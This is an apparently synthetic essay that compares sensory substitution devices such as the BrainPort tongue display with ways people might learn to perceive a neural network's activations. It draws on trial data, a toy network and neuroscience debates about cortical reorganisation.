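# Sensory substitution as a model for interpreting neural networks

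## What sensory substitution is, and how it might apply to neural networks

After 33 years without sight, Roger Behm picked balls of different sizes off a table and dropped them into a cup. He was using a tongue display, a grid of electrodes that presents a camera image as a pattern of weak currents on the tongue. Eagleman and Perrotta (2023), in *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices*, quote him as saying that he reached for the balls directly and did not have to grope.

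The tongue display is a sensory substitution device, which converts signals that people normally receive through one sense into stimuli for another. Engineers have built such devices since the 1960s, mostly for blind and deaf people. Using the same technique to convey a quantity that no human sense detects, such as the direction of magnetic north, is called sensory augmentation. Both depend on plasticity, the way experience changes the brain's responses or connections.

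People might be able to learn in the same way to take in the internal activity of an AI model. A neural network computes with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for, mostly using plots, statistics and verbal labels. Christopher Olah's essay *Visualizing Representations* (2015) came close to proposing another method. In a passage on senses that humans lack, Olah argued that the data for new senses already exists and that the obstacle is getting it to the brain in a usable form. However, there is no established research programme on this comparison, and most of it has to be inferred from work done for other purposes.

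### The parts of a device

*Sensory Substitution* (Lenay, Gapenne and colleagues, 2004) divides a sensory substitution device into a sensor, an electronic coupling system and a stimulator. The coupling system applies a code, a fixed rule for turning the sensor's signals into stimuli. On the BrainPort, a commercial tongue display, bright points in the image become strong current, grey points medium current and dark points no current, at the corresponding places on the tongue. This code keeps the layout of the picture, but others do not. For example, the vOICe, which plays camera images as sound, sweeps across the scene from left to right and uses pitch for height and loudness for brightness. *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* (Deroy and Auvray, 2012) calls this code largely arbitrary.

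Users need practice, and Deroy and Auvray cite an estimate of about eight hours for reasonable performance with a tongue display. Feedback and control of the sensor matter too. Lenay and colleagues quote a finding that people using an early device, which pressed camera images onto the skin, did no better than chance after 60 trials if they could neither move the camera nor find out whether their answers were right. Because these users lacked both, the finding doesn't show which matters more.

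An experiment by Lenay's group tested the role of movement. A blindfolded person wore a single light-sensitive cell on one finger and held a vibrator in the other hand. The vibrator was either on or off, depending on whether enough light reached the cell from a cone about 20 degrees wide. After several minutes of sweeping the arm, people could point to a light source and judge roughly how far away it was. When they stopped moving, the impression of an object in space disappeared, and they felt vibrations unconnected with their own movements only on the skin. Lenay and colleagues conclude that there is no perception without action. This device is weak evidence for such a general claim, because one motionless cell gives almost no information about direction, whereas a grid of several hundred points has a layout even at rest. The experiment does show that people can locate a light with very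 simple hardware when they control its movement.

### Layers, activations, embeddings and features

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum, and puts every result through a fixed function. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) writes this as x ↦ σ(Wx + b), where W contains the weights and b the constants, both set by training, and σ is the fixed function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output is the activation of one unit, or neuron.

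A toy network makes this concrete. Its input is a picture of two pixels, with brightness L on the left and R on the right, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Its one layer has three units, with weights chosen by hand:

- unit 1 = max(0, L − R)
- unit 2 = max(0, R − L)
- unit 3 = max(0, L + R − 1)

The output is unit 1 minus unit 2. A positive output means "brighter on the left", a negative one "brighter on the right".

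| Picture | L | R | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The pattern (0.7, 0, 0.1) is the layer's representation of picture A. It is also called an embedding when we treat it as a point in a space with three axes, where distance stands for dissimilarity. A lies 0.2 from B and about 0.99 from C, so the layer places the two left-bright pictures close together and the right-bright one far away. A dark grey picture (0.3, 0.3) and a mid-grey one (0.5, 0.5) both produce (0, 0, 0), so no display attached to this layer could help a person tell them apart.

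A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, often as a direction in the space of activations. In this example, left-right contrast is a feature encoded by the direction (1, −1, 0). Multiplying each activation by the matching number and adding the results gives 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and −0.7 for C. No single unit encodes all of the contrast, because unit 1 falls to zero whenever the right pixel is brighter.

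Overall brightness is harder to classify as a feature, because unit 3 tracks it (above a threshold) but the output doesn't depend on unit 3. Levine's glossary defines a feature loosely, as a property that a network represents in its activations, so brightness would count. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require that changing the feature should change the network's behaviour, and by that standard brightness is not a feature. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers have also applied the word to single neurons, to directions, to entries in a dictionary of directions extracted by a second network, and to parts of circuits.

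Real layers have thousands of units and seem to represent many more features than that. The leading hypothesis is that networks store features as overlapping directions, which works as long as few are active at once. Levine illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72 degrees apart. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, reading one of them gives 1.31, because the other adds 0.31. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, but they consider its most visible sign well documented, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A display that gave every neuron its own electrode would therefore present the learner with mixtures of features.

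### Device and network side by side

| Part | Tongue display | Neural network | Obvious counterpart in interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source signal | Brightness across a camera image | Activations of a layer | Yes |
| Code | Brighter point, stronger current | A rule from activations, or from features, to stimuli | Yes |
| Display | Electrodes on the tongue | A screen, sound, vibration or current | Yes |
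| Learner | A blind person who practises | A researcher or auditor who practises | Yes |
| Feedback | The hand closes on the ball or misses it | A correct account of what the activations mean | **No** |
| Test of success | The ball lands in the cup | Unsettled | **No** |

Control of the sensor carries over to neural networks rather well. A researcher can feed a network any input and watch the activations change, much as a user moves a camera around. The researcher can also alter the activations directly, which has no equivalent for a camera user.

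The code and the display have counterparts too, but the amount of data is a problem. Eagleman and Perrotta estimate that conveying everything the inner ear picks up would take several thousand motors on the skin. Their wristband has four, so it compresses sound into a few frequency bands. Its designers could do that because they already knew which aspects of sound matter to a listener. A researcher studying a network's layer is trying to discover something close to that knowledge. Olah compared the usual ways of fitting such data into an existing sense to reducing an image to its average colour.

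Feedback is harder to supply. Behm could check his perception by touch each time he reached for a ball, but the true explanation of a language model's output is often unavailable, and open-ended tasks may have several valid explanations, as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) points out. Expert opinion is an unreliable substitute. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) used published expert explanations to grade an automated system on six tasks and found that those explanations could themselves be subjective or incomplete. *Pando* (2026) avoids this problem by testing interpretability methods on models whose behaviour follows a known decision tree. People could in principle practise on the same models and check their answers, but it is unknown whether the skill would transfer to networks that weren't built for the purpose.

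*Pando* scores a method by whether it helps to predict what the model will do, and warns that without such checks an evaluation may reward a plausible story. Levine asks researchers to change something inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation implies. In the toy network, someone who understands the left-right direction should predict that raising unit 2 from 0 to 1 on picture A moves the output from 0.7 to −0.3 and flips the answer. Both tests are reasonable, but neither gives as clear a result as a ball landing in a cup, and a learner could pass the prediction test by studying the network's past answers without looking at its activations.

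### Three claims that need different evidence

"Sensing" a network can mean several things, the most modest being that people can learn an arbitrary code. Tests of this must include stimuli that the learners never practised on, because a person can memorise twenty pairs of buzzes and objects without learning any rule. Deroy and Auvray note that if people learned purely by association, each new item would take as much work as the last. It also helps to compare different codes on the same task, as *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems* did with two groups of adults who learned to recognise words by touch. Networks are a demanding case because many codes rely on links that people already make, such as those between felt and seen shapes or between high pitch and small or bright things, and the order of the units in a layer offers no such links. Retraining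 the network from scratch can also change that order, so a skill learned on one version may not carry over to the next.

A bolder claim is that people can learn a quantity their senses don't detect. Behm's success only weakly supports this, because he knew what balls and cups were before he put the device on. Better evidence would come from people learning a quantity like magnetic north and using it on tasks they can't solve with their ordinary senses. Even then, people who wear a compass belt already have the idea of north. They may have no such prior idea of a network's features. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have any natural human description, and they call the study of concepts outside human categories underexplored.

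The most important claim for interpretability is that people can learn what a network represents, and the evidence from sensory substitution devices counts against it. Behm learned about the balls and nothing about the camera, and users of a good device stop noticing it. Olah's essay compares this to looking through a telescope, which the viewer notices only when something is wrong, such as a scratch on the lens. The interpretability researcher wants to learn about the telescope itself. Someone who practised on an animal classifier's activations might well learn to recognise dogs by them, which would show that the activations carry information about dogs but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a person who reads brightness off unit 3 has not learned how the toy network reaches its answer. A better test is whether the learner can predict from the display when the network's answer will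 differ from the one they would give unaided. If so, they have learned something about the network.

### Perceiving a display and having it translated

Lenay and colleagues describe trained use of a device as implicit, meaning that users don't need to reason consciously about the sensations. Eagleman and Perrotta are more cautious, even though both worked for Neosensory, which makes sensory wristbands. They say a wristband that signals heat might come to feel like touching a hot stove, or it might remain an alert that the wearer interprets, and that each device must be investigated separately to find out which. Deroy and Auvray doubt that the devices provide a new sense at all and compare using them to reading. A practised reader understands text without effort, but reading is a second route to meaning, built on the spoken language the reader already had.

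Fluent reading would be enough for interpreting a network. It matters more whether the person interprets the display themselves or is given an interpretation, as with an activation explainer, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Given picture A, a display would deliver stimuli of strength 0.7, 0 and 0.1, which mean nothing to a beginner. An explainer might return "the left side is brighter", which anyone can understand at once. But the same sentence also fits picture B, while a practised user of the display could tell the two pictures apart.

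Barez and colleagues report doubts that natural language can faithfully describe all of a network's meaningful computation, and this is the best reason to want a display that people learn to perceive. But if Deroy and Auvray are right, trained users of sensory substitution devices depend on concepts they already have. As of 2012, Deroy and Auvray knew of no test in which users had faced kinds of stimuli about which they had no prior knowledge.

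## Camera images felt on the back and the tongue

In the late 1960s the neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco built a vision aid into a dental chair. *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969) announced it in *Nature*, and *Seeing with the skin*, by White, Saunders and colleagues, described a year later what people could do with it. The sitter leaned against 400 small vibrators in a 20 × 20 grid about 25 cm across, and aimed a television camera on a tripod by turning two wheels. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was bright and stayed still when it was dark, with no levels in between.

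Thirty blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people tried the chair. Seven of those born blind each spent over 40 hours in the chair and practised on about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but often needed ten seconds or less by its fifth appearance. They also became faster at identifying new objects as the collection grew, which suggests that they were learning something general about the code.

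These seven could also describe several objects on a table, even when one partly hid another. They judged depth largely by height in the picture, since objects farther back appear higher. One experienced user, a psychologist, had taught students for years that a nearer object fills more of the view, but he first perceived this himself in the chair, when someone moved an object towards the camera and the pattern on his back grew.

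### From a chair to a mouthpiece

White and colleagues thought that the coarse display limited their users more than the skin did. But they also observed that switching off half the vibrators made surprisingly little difference when people had to detect small details, which fits poorly with that explanation. A later review, *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* (2019), attributes the trouble to the skin of the back, which it says could not handle the resolution of the vibrating picture. It adds that outdoor scenes easily overloaded the users.

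The tongue solved some of the practical problems. Bach-y-Rita, Tyler and Kaczmarek (2003), in *Seeing with the Brain*, explain that its receptors lie close to the surface and that saliva conducts well, so it needs only about 3% of the voltage that a fingertip does. Their tongue display had 144 electrodes in a 12 × 12 grid. The BrainPort, which Bach-y-Rita's company Wicab developed from this work, has about 400 in a 20 × 20 grid, on a plate roughly 3 cm across. *Performance of Real-world Functional Tasks Using an Updated Oral Electronic Vision Device* gives the settings of a later model, the BrainPort Vision Pro. From camera to tongue, the signal takes this path:

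1. A camera on the headset takes a grey picture. The user aims it by turning the head and can zoom, which changes the field of view from about 47 degrees to about 3.
2. A processor reduces the picture to a grid of roughly 20 × 20 points. At the widest setting each point covers a little over 2 degrees, or some 2 cm of a table half a metre away, so a coffee mug is about four points wide. Zooming in spreads the mug over more points and pushes the rest of the table out of view.
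3. The processor converts brightness into strength of current. The user sets the overall strength, up to 17 volts, and can sharpen edges or swap light and dark.
4. The electrodes deliver very short pulses. In the 12 × 12 version a pulse lasted 40 millionths of a second, and each active electrode gave three of them in quick succession, fifty times a second. The inactive electrodes carried the current back.
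5. The tongue receives the picture with its lower edge at the tip and its upper edge towards the throat.

The back and sides of the tongue need up to 32% more stimulation before a person feels anything. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues wrote software that lets users increase the stimulation in these regions, which makes it easier to feel but doesn't supply finer detail. The top of every picture lands on the back of the tongue, and Pamir and colleagues named the poor resolution there in the title of their 2020 paper, *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck*.

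Adding electrodes would probably not help much. In the ASME article *BrainPort for the Blind*, Wicab's Richard Hogle recalls that few people could tell a 20 × 20 electrode grid from a 25 × 25 one.

White and colleagues also warned against treating the grid as 400 separate signals, and doubted that anyone would have recognised objects from 400 sensations designed to be as distinct as possible. They thought people can take in a lot of information when it is organised like a scene, but struggle with a few artificially encoded signals. If they are right, a camera picture is an easy case, because neighbouring points on the back or tongue correspond to neighbouring parts of the scene, whereas neighbouring units in a network layer may have nothing in common.

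### What people learned to recognise

People using the chair stayed near chance when they had neither control of the camera nor correction. White and colleagues also tested people with correction but apparently no camera movement, which helps separate the two factors. The table lists these scores alongside those from *Shape Discrimination Using the Tongue* (Vincent, Tang and colleagues, 2016), in which a computer sent shapes and lines directly to a BrainPort, without a camera.

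| Task | People | Practice | Chance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, square or triangle on the back; camera fixed, no correction | Not reported | 60 trials | 33% | Near chance |
| The same, with correction | Not reported | 54 trials | 33% | 60% |
| The same, with correction and a movable camera | Not reported | 54 trials | 33% | 100% |
| Direction in which a checkerboard tilts, on the back; movable camera | 6 blind | 15–40 hours | 25% | 83% |
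| Circle or square on the tongue for half a second | 11 sighted | 200 trials | 50% | 57.7% |
| One of three line directions on the tongue for half a second | 14 sighted | One practice block | 33% | 83.5% |

With correction, people in the chair scored well above chance. Controlling the camera as well brought them close to perfect accuracy and cut their answering time from about six seconds to one second or less. However, White and colleagues report no group that controlled the camera without correction, so the separate effect of camera movement remains unknown.

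People can learn to recognise shapes on the tongue, but they do it slowly. The low score for circles and squares, which 200 practice trials with feedback barely improved, came from a BrainPort test that allowed only half a second, too little time to explore a shape. Vincent and colleagues chose that limit because a person wearing a camera can rarely hold it still for longer, and they note that successful studies often gave people a minute or so. In one of these, by Ptito and colleagues in 2012, accuracy on simple shapes rose from about 55% to 90% after 150 minutes of training, though each answer still took five to ten seconds.

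Sampaio and colleagues (2001), as summarised by Vincent and colleagues, measured how small a pattern people could make out by presenting the letter E to the tongue in different sizes and orientations on a 12 × 12 grid. Nine hours of training improved average acuity from 20/860 to 20/430. At 20/430, a person six metres away needs an E about 19 cm tall, compared with 9 mm for someone with normal sight. This acuity depends on the camera as well as the tongue, because zooming in would let the same tongue resolve a smaller letter. *Tactile-'visual' acuity of the tongue in early blind individuals* (Chebat, Rainville and colleagues, 2007) compared 15 people blind from early in life with 24 sighted people and found no overall difference, although more of the blind group reached the highest scores.

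Nau and colleagues (2013) gave people 15 hours of training on the BrainPort. Their scores improved for striped patterns and for a white E on a black background, but not for a black E on white. The BrainPort's code turns white into stimulation, so a white E becomes a stimulated shape on an unstimulated background, and a black E becomes an unstimulated shape surrounded by stimulation. Both versions contain the same information, but the users seem to have learned to feel stimulated shapes without fully learning the code. A test that used only white letters would have missed this.

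The trial behind the BrainPort's US authorisation in 2015 tested participants on everyday tasks. It enrolled 75 profoundly blind people at seven centres in the United States and Canada (Grant, Spencer and colleagues, 2016, *Rendimiento funcional del dispositivo BrainPort V100 en personas con ceguera profunda*, the Spanish edition of their paper). After ten hours of training, participants were to use the device at home for a year, and 57 completed the trial. There was no control group.

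For the object test, a softball, a mug, a highlighter and a plastic banana lay in a row on black cloth, and the participant had two minutes to touch the one the tester named. Choosing at random would give 5 correct answers out of 20 on average. At the end of the year, 52 of the 57 people passed by getting at least ten right. Grant and colleagues report this as a success rate of 91.2%, but that is the share of people who passed, and a person could pass while failing half the trials.

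In a hallway with four signs, 33 of the 57 participants found and touched the correct sign within ten minutes. The same number could read at least six of ten short words. The trial's targets required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 35% for the signs and 50% for the words. It was 45.1% for both, so only the sign result met its target.

In *De Novo Classification Request for BrainPort V100*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reports a worst-case analysis that counts all 18 dropouts as failures. On that count, 52 of 75 people (69%) passed the object test, which was still above the target. The FDA authorised the device for orientation, mobility and object recognition, alongside a cane or guide dog, but not for reading.

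The trial's results may look better than they are for two reasons. Wicab employed two of the ten authors and a third was its consultant, which is common in device trials. More importantly, the trial compared the BrainPort with no aid at all. At the start, participants weren't allowed to use the BrainPort or any other device or technique, and nobody passed. So the trial doesn't show that the BrainPort works better than feeling around on the table with a hand.

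The later trial of the Vision Pro had the same weakness. It enrolled 22 people who had lost their sight through injury, and 17 finished the year. Their average scores out of ten rose from 1.4 to 9.1 on common objects and from 0 to 4.4 on words. Twelve of the 17 could walk around a cardboard box in their path.

A participant choosing between a banana, a ball, a mug and a pen can identify the banana just by feeling something long and curved, so it is unclear in what sense they have "recognised" it. Both trials used the same objects and words at every assessment, and Grant and colleagues concede that practice on the task could account for improvement. *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, a paper on visual prostheses, argues more broadly that multiple-choice tests offer no protection against misleading cues, especially after repeated training, so a good score can't prove that a device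 has restored vision.

Some people never get that far. Pamir and colleagues trained 29 blind people on the BrainPort, in a course that ran from simple lines to letters and solid objects, and 17 completed every step. Of the rest, some made no progress even after 12 hours, and others lost interest, could not feel the strongest stimulation or could not keep the device in their mouths. People who finish such a course may still depend heavily on knowing the possible answers. The same problem would arise with a network. A person who knows that the input was one of four animals might pick the right one from a single crude difference in the activations, and would then fail when a fifth was added.

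### Objects out in space

People in the chair described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved the camera themselves. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* quotes the 1969 report, which describes the information as seeming to come from in front of the camera. Some users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. Researchers call this distal attribution, which means locating the cause of a sensation at a distance from the body.

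White and colleagues proposed that the decisive factor was a match between how users moved the sensor and how the pattern shifted as a result. They thought it plausible that this match was both necessary and sufficient for people to attribute what they felt to a stable outside world. The idea has been influential, and *The co-constitution of the self and the world*, for example, treats Bach-y-Rita's work as a way to study how perception arises from action.

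The evidence consisted of users' spontaneous remarks, and White and colleagues did not run a controlled test of where people located the objects. A separate claim is that moving the camera helps people tell things apart. Beginners' scores for circles, squares and triangles support this, but six experienced blind users later judged whether bars were vertical or horizontal almost perfectly while hardly moving the camera. White and colleagues admitted they had been wrong to assume that a fixed camera made such judgements more or less impossible. All six did move the camera for the tilted checkerboard, because they had trouble feeling which edge was nearer.

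The other claim, that people perceive objects as out in space because they control the camera's movement, needs a stricter test. Moving the camera gives a person control, but it also produces a richer signal. To separate the two, an experimenter could record the stimulation one person produces by moving the camera and play it to another person who sits still. If only the first person perceived an object at a distance, control itself would matter.

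*Where Is the Action in Perception?* (2020) came closer to such a test, using a device that conveys information through touch. Participants moved themselves in one condition and were moved in the other. Active movement gave no advantage. The paper argues that this favours the modest view that movement is a useful way to gather information over the stronger view that movement is part of perceiving. But several participants said they judged width by counting and comparing, so they may not have been perceiving width at all. The result is therefore weak evidence against either view.

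*The Unfolding Space Glove* (2022) reports results that fit the original hypothesis less well. Participants explored their surroundings by moving a hand in a glove that conveyed the layout as vibration. Their comments linked the vibrations closely to space and to their own movements, but gave no clear sign that they felt objects as being outside their bodies. They had worn the glove for only two hours, whereas many of Bach-y-Rita's early users had 20 to 40 hours of training. Users' own movement therefore doesn't seem to be enough in the short term, and long practice may also be needed.

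People whom Lenay's group tested with a single light sensor on one finger could point to a lamp after a few minutes. That is a much easier test, since someone who feels only a buzz on the skin could work out where to point. For a person learning to read a network, the better-supported finding is that control and correction together speed up learning. But a camera user has an advantage here too, because turning a camera to the left always shifts the whole picture to the right, while small changes to a network's input may not shift its activations as regularly.

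### Touch, vision or something else

Researchers disagree about whether a user who perceives a cup on the table in front of them is having a form of visual experience. The philosopher Ned Block holds that the experience remains one of touch. His view is compatible with the user perceiving the cup out in space, because touch can reach beyond the skin. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues compare their device to a long cane, whose user notices the kerb or the puddle rather than the pressure in the hand, and nobody thinks that using a cane is a form of seeing.

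The psychologist Kevin O'Regan takes the opposite position, that the experience moves to the sense the device replaces. He is known for the theory that each sense has its own rules for how its input changes as we move. The chair follows some of the rules of vision: the pattern grows as an object approaches, near things hide far ones, and everything shifts when the camera turns. Users who duck when the image grows seem to be treating it as sight. But a sudden spread of vibration across the back might make anyone flinch, and White and colleagues describe no comparison that would rule out this explanation.

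Other reports from users suggest that the devices did not fully replace sight. Experienced blind users of the early systems could make out faces and printed pictures, but Bach-y-Rita and colleagues say that many of these images disappointed them. A centrefold carried no emotional message, and the face of a wife or girlfriend was even unpleasant because it conveyed no affection. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues compare this to swear words in a language learned as an adult, and suggest that the feeling might come with long use. They also mention a blind infant who smiled on recognising a toy. If they are right, the emotion was missing because the users had no history with such images, and the sense involved had little to do with it.

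Malika Auvray and her colleagues argue that using a device produces a new or mixed kind of experience, which draws on both touch and vision and differs from one person to another. In a later study of a device that turns images into sound, Auvray's group found that the experience partly resembled hearing and partly resembled vision. This view has become more widely accepted, and it fits the mixed reports better than the view that the experience is touch or the view that it is vision. It is also harder to refute, because almost any report is compatible with a mixture. Brain imaging has not settled the matter, since activity in a blind user's visual cortex could mean either that the person sees or that this region processes shapes from any sense.

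Task scores can't settle it either, because the user's ability to pick up the cup is consistent with all three views. Part of the dispute doesn't apply to network activations, because a display of them wouldn't replace a human sense and so has no original experience to resemble. The question of whether the learner still has to attend to each buzz remains, and the answer affects how much information a person can handle at once.

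### Why few blind people use these devices

More than fifty years after the chair, such devices are still rare outside laboratories. Usage in the two BrainPort trials hints at why. Both trials asked participants to use the device for at least five hours a month, and average use was about 15 hours a quarter. The device logged this in the first trial, and participants reported it in the second. That is roughly the minimum, or about ten minutes a day. People who found the BrainPort indispensable would presumably have used it more.

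They had some reason to hold back. The BrainPort's instructions recommend staying within the usage levels in the trial, on average about 250 to 400 minutes a month, because nobody had studied heavier use over the long term. The device also interferes with talking and eating because it sits in the mouth, and participants in the second trial complained mainly about comfort. Vincent and colleagues put the price at about US$10,000. A buyer must also complete training with a qualified instructor and keep using a cane or guide dog afterwards.

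A cane is cheap and takes far less concentration than the BrainPort. The BrainPort adds information about things beyond the cane's reach, such as a sign or a window, and participants valued this. In the second trial they praised the zoom and the chance to find objects and doorways without help. But for many people these benefits don't seem to justify the effort of interpreting a coarse, slow picture. A display of network activations would similarly have to be compared with plots and written summaries, which an auditor can use with little or no training.

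The small market has also made the BrainPort vulnerable. According to Xconomy's *Wicab’s Wearable Vision Device Nears U.S. Market, Thanks to Google*, Wicab was close to failing before it concentrated on vision and received help from the US military and Google. It is unclear whether people can still buy a BrainPort in 2026. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE* page, part of the US register of medical devices, still listed the V100 as "In Commercial Distribution" in June 2025. In June 2026, the *BrainPort* page of Chicago Lighthouse, which serves blind people, still described the device and named a person to contact. But a register entry can outlast sales, and the Lighthouse page has no date, so neither establishes that Wicab still makes or sells the device.

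## Spoken words turned into vibration under two codes

A person who learns to use a device may memorise its signals one by one, or may put existing parts of the brain to a new use. To separate these possibilities, Srikanth Damera and colleagues at Georgetown University taught 20 adults with no sensory loss to recognise spoken words as vibration on the skin. Their paper, *Metamodal Coupling of Vibrotactile and Auditory Speech Processing Systems*, compares two codes, of which each person learned one:

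- The vocoded code followed the sound of the voice. A vocoder splits speech into frequency bands and tracks the strength of each band from moment to moment. The vibration therefore rose and fell with much the same timing as the spoken word.
- The token-based code was more abstract. It gave each phoneme, or unit of speech sound, its own pattern of vibration. A word became a series of fixed patterns, and their timing did not closely match the voice.

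Both codes preserved the similarities between words, so that words people find alike by ear also had similar vibrations.

The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to find the areas that respond to heard speech. These areas lie in the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge along each side of the brain. The two groups learned to recognise the words equally well, but the vibrations activated the speech areas only in the vocoded group. Activity in the areas for hearing and touch also became more closely linked after training, again only in that group.

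Damera and colleagues explain the difference using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: what a system computes, how it encodes and processes the information, and what hardware it runs on. Earlier theories held that a brain area will process input from a new sense if the task is the same and the necessary connections exist, which covers Marr's first and third levels. Damera and colleagues add the second level, how the information is encoded. Auditory areas in adults are sensitive to how speech changes over time, so a vibration has to change in a similar way before these areas can use it. Otherwise, they suggest, people may fall back on memorising which word each vibration stands for, as they would memorise the translation of a foreign word.

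Because the scores were equal, we can't tell from a good score which kind of learning took place. The experiment also suggests that preserving similarities is not enough to engage existing brain areas, which is relevant to codes that preserve the distances between embeddings.

The finding about the token group is less secure. The study divided 20 people between two codes, so it could have missed faint activity in that group's speech areas, or the activity might have appeared after longer practice. The scans also don't show whether the vocoded group relied on the speech areas to recognize words. Testing this would require disrupting those areas and seeing whether word recognition got worse.

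Experiments that combine vibration with ordinary hearing support the emphasis on timing. In *Vibrotactile speech cues are associated with enhanced auditory processing* (2025), Schulte, Marozeau and colleagues played sentences in noise to 21 adults while a small vibrator under one fingertip marked syllable onsets. They linked the vibration to enhanced processing in auditory areas, including the superior temporal gyrus. *Can you feel what I am saying?* (2026) reports that vibration synchronised with a speaker's voice helped people follow that speaker among several others, and that the right auditory cortex tracked the syllables more closely.

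This benefit seems to need little learning. In *Resting-state functional connectivity changes following audio-tactile speech training* (2025), vibration derived from speech let people cope with noise 4 to 6 decibels louder, or roughly two and a half to four times as powerful, and training did not increase the advantage. But these people could also hear the speech, so the vibration may only have signaled when to listen, which is much simpler than conveying the words.

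A closer parallel is a 2007 study by Amir Amedi and colleagues, which Deroy and Auvray describe. When expert users of the vOICe recognised objects from the shape information in its sounds, they showed activity in a brain area that normally responds to shapes people see or touch. The area did not respond this way in people who had only learned which sound belonged to which object.

### The tongue display and the visual cortex

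An earlier brain-imaging study of the tongue display had also found that people could learn a task without the same change in brain activity, although it compared different groups of people using the same code. In *Cross-modal plasticity revealed by electrotactile stimulation of the tongue*, Ptito, Moesgaard and colleagues (2005) trained six people blind from birth and five blindfolded sighted people to judge the orientation of a letter on the tongue. Both groups learned the task in seven one-hour sessions. Before training, the task produced no significant change in activity in the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that contains the main visual areas. After training, the task increased activity there in the blind group but not in the sighted group.

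Earlier studies had mostly scanned blind people with years of Braille practice, which might by itself have changed how their brains respond to touch. Ptito's team used the tongue because electrical patterns on it are equally new to blind and sighted people, as Ptito, Chebat and Kupers explain in *The blind get a taste of vision*. The 2005 result therefore suggests that a brain deprived of sight responds differently to the same short training course. The sighted group also showed that people can learn the task without a detectable increase in visual cortex activity.

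The same group later tested whether the visual cortex had become linked to touch. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which activates or disrupts part of the brain with magnetic pulses from outside the skull. Before training, stimulating the visual cortex produced no sensations of touch. Deroy and Auvray report that after training, three of eight early-blind people and one of five late-blind people felt something on the tongue.

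It is less clear what the visual cortex was doing during the task. Visual imagery is unlikely to explain its activity in people who have never seen, as *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* (2012) argues about a similar result. But the activity might start in regions that handle attention and decisions, and only then spread to the visual cortex. *Are Supramodality and Cross-Modal Plasticity the Yin and Yang of Brain Development?* (2016) cites evidence that, in blind users of such devices, visual cortex responses depend mainly on the task and not on the sense that supplies the signal.

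### Whether the cortex reorganises

Ptito's team took the deprivation view, in which the visual cortex reorganises without its normal input and other senses take it over. Under the metamodal theory, which Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Roy Hamilton proposed in 2001, brain areas instead specialise in tasks and can accept information from any suitable sense. An area that tracks moving objects, for instance, would normally use sight but could also work from sound or touch. The Georgetown experiment tested this theory in people with intact senses, where earlier results had been mixed.

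In *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, Park and Fine (2024) combine the metamodal theory with an account of how people learn to read, in which new skills reuse older brain circuits and inherit their limits. They suggest that much of the change in a blind person's brain comes from learning demanding skills, with a longer period of heightened plasticity in childhood. The brain's main motion area fits this account well because it responds to moving sounds in people who lost their sight early.

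The early visual areas are harder to explain. In people blind from birth, these areas respond to grammar, arithmetic and memory tasks, none of which resembles detecting edges. Park and Fine reply that the areas also process sequences and familiarity, and that the brain might reuse these abilities for language or mathematics. This is possible, but a theory is hard to refute if it allows an area several roles, some of them not obvious.

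In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) reject the idea that brain areas take on new functions. They would accept that an area had reorganised only if it received a new kind of input, performed a computation it doesn't perform in a typical brain, and thereby contributed to behaviour. They think no case meets all three conditions, and that experience strengthens existing connections and abilities.

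The hardest case for Makin and Krakauer is an experiment that redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the auditory pathway. Cells in the auditory cortex became selective for the orientation of lines, as cells in the visual cortex are. The ferrets could detect light through this pathway, and lost the ability when researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. Makin and Krakauer answer that detecting a signal is a generic operation that auditory cortex performs anyway. The behavioural test didn't require the ferrets to use the new selectivity for lines.

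Makin and Krakauer consider the evidence from blind people even weaker. In one experiment, magnetic stimulation over the visual cortex doubled blind people's errors in reading Braille. But it disrupted reading more than stimulation of the brain's hand area did, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. The effects of such pulses also spread beyond their target. Makin and Krakauer give more weight to evidence from children born with dense cataracts. After surgery as late as age 12, these children can see something immediately and are susceptible to some visual illusions. If other functions had taken over their visual cortex, restoring sight should not have worked so quickly, although the children may have had some residual vision before surgery.

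Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain all the findings. In people born blind, some visual areas respond more strongly to sentences with complex grammar and to harder mathematical problems, and greater activity is associated with better performance on grammar tasks. Xiao and colleagues use the word "reorganization" only for changes in when visual areas become active and which other regions they work with. They don't claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

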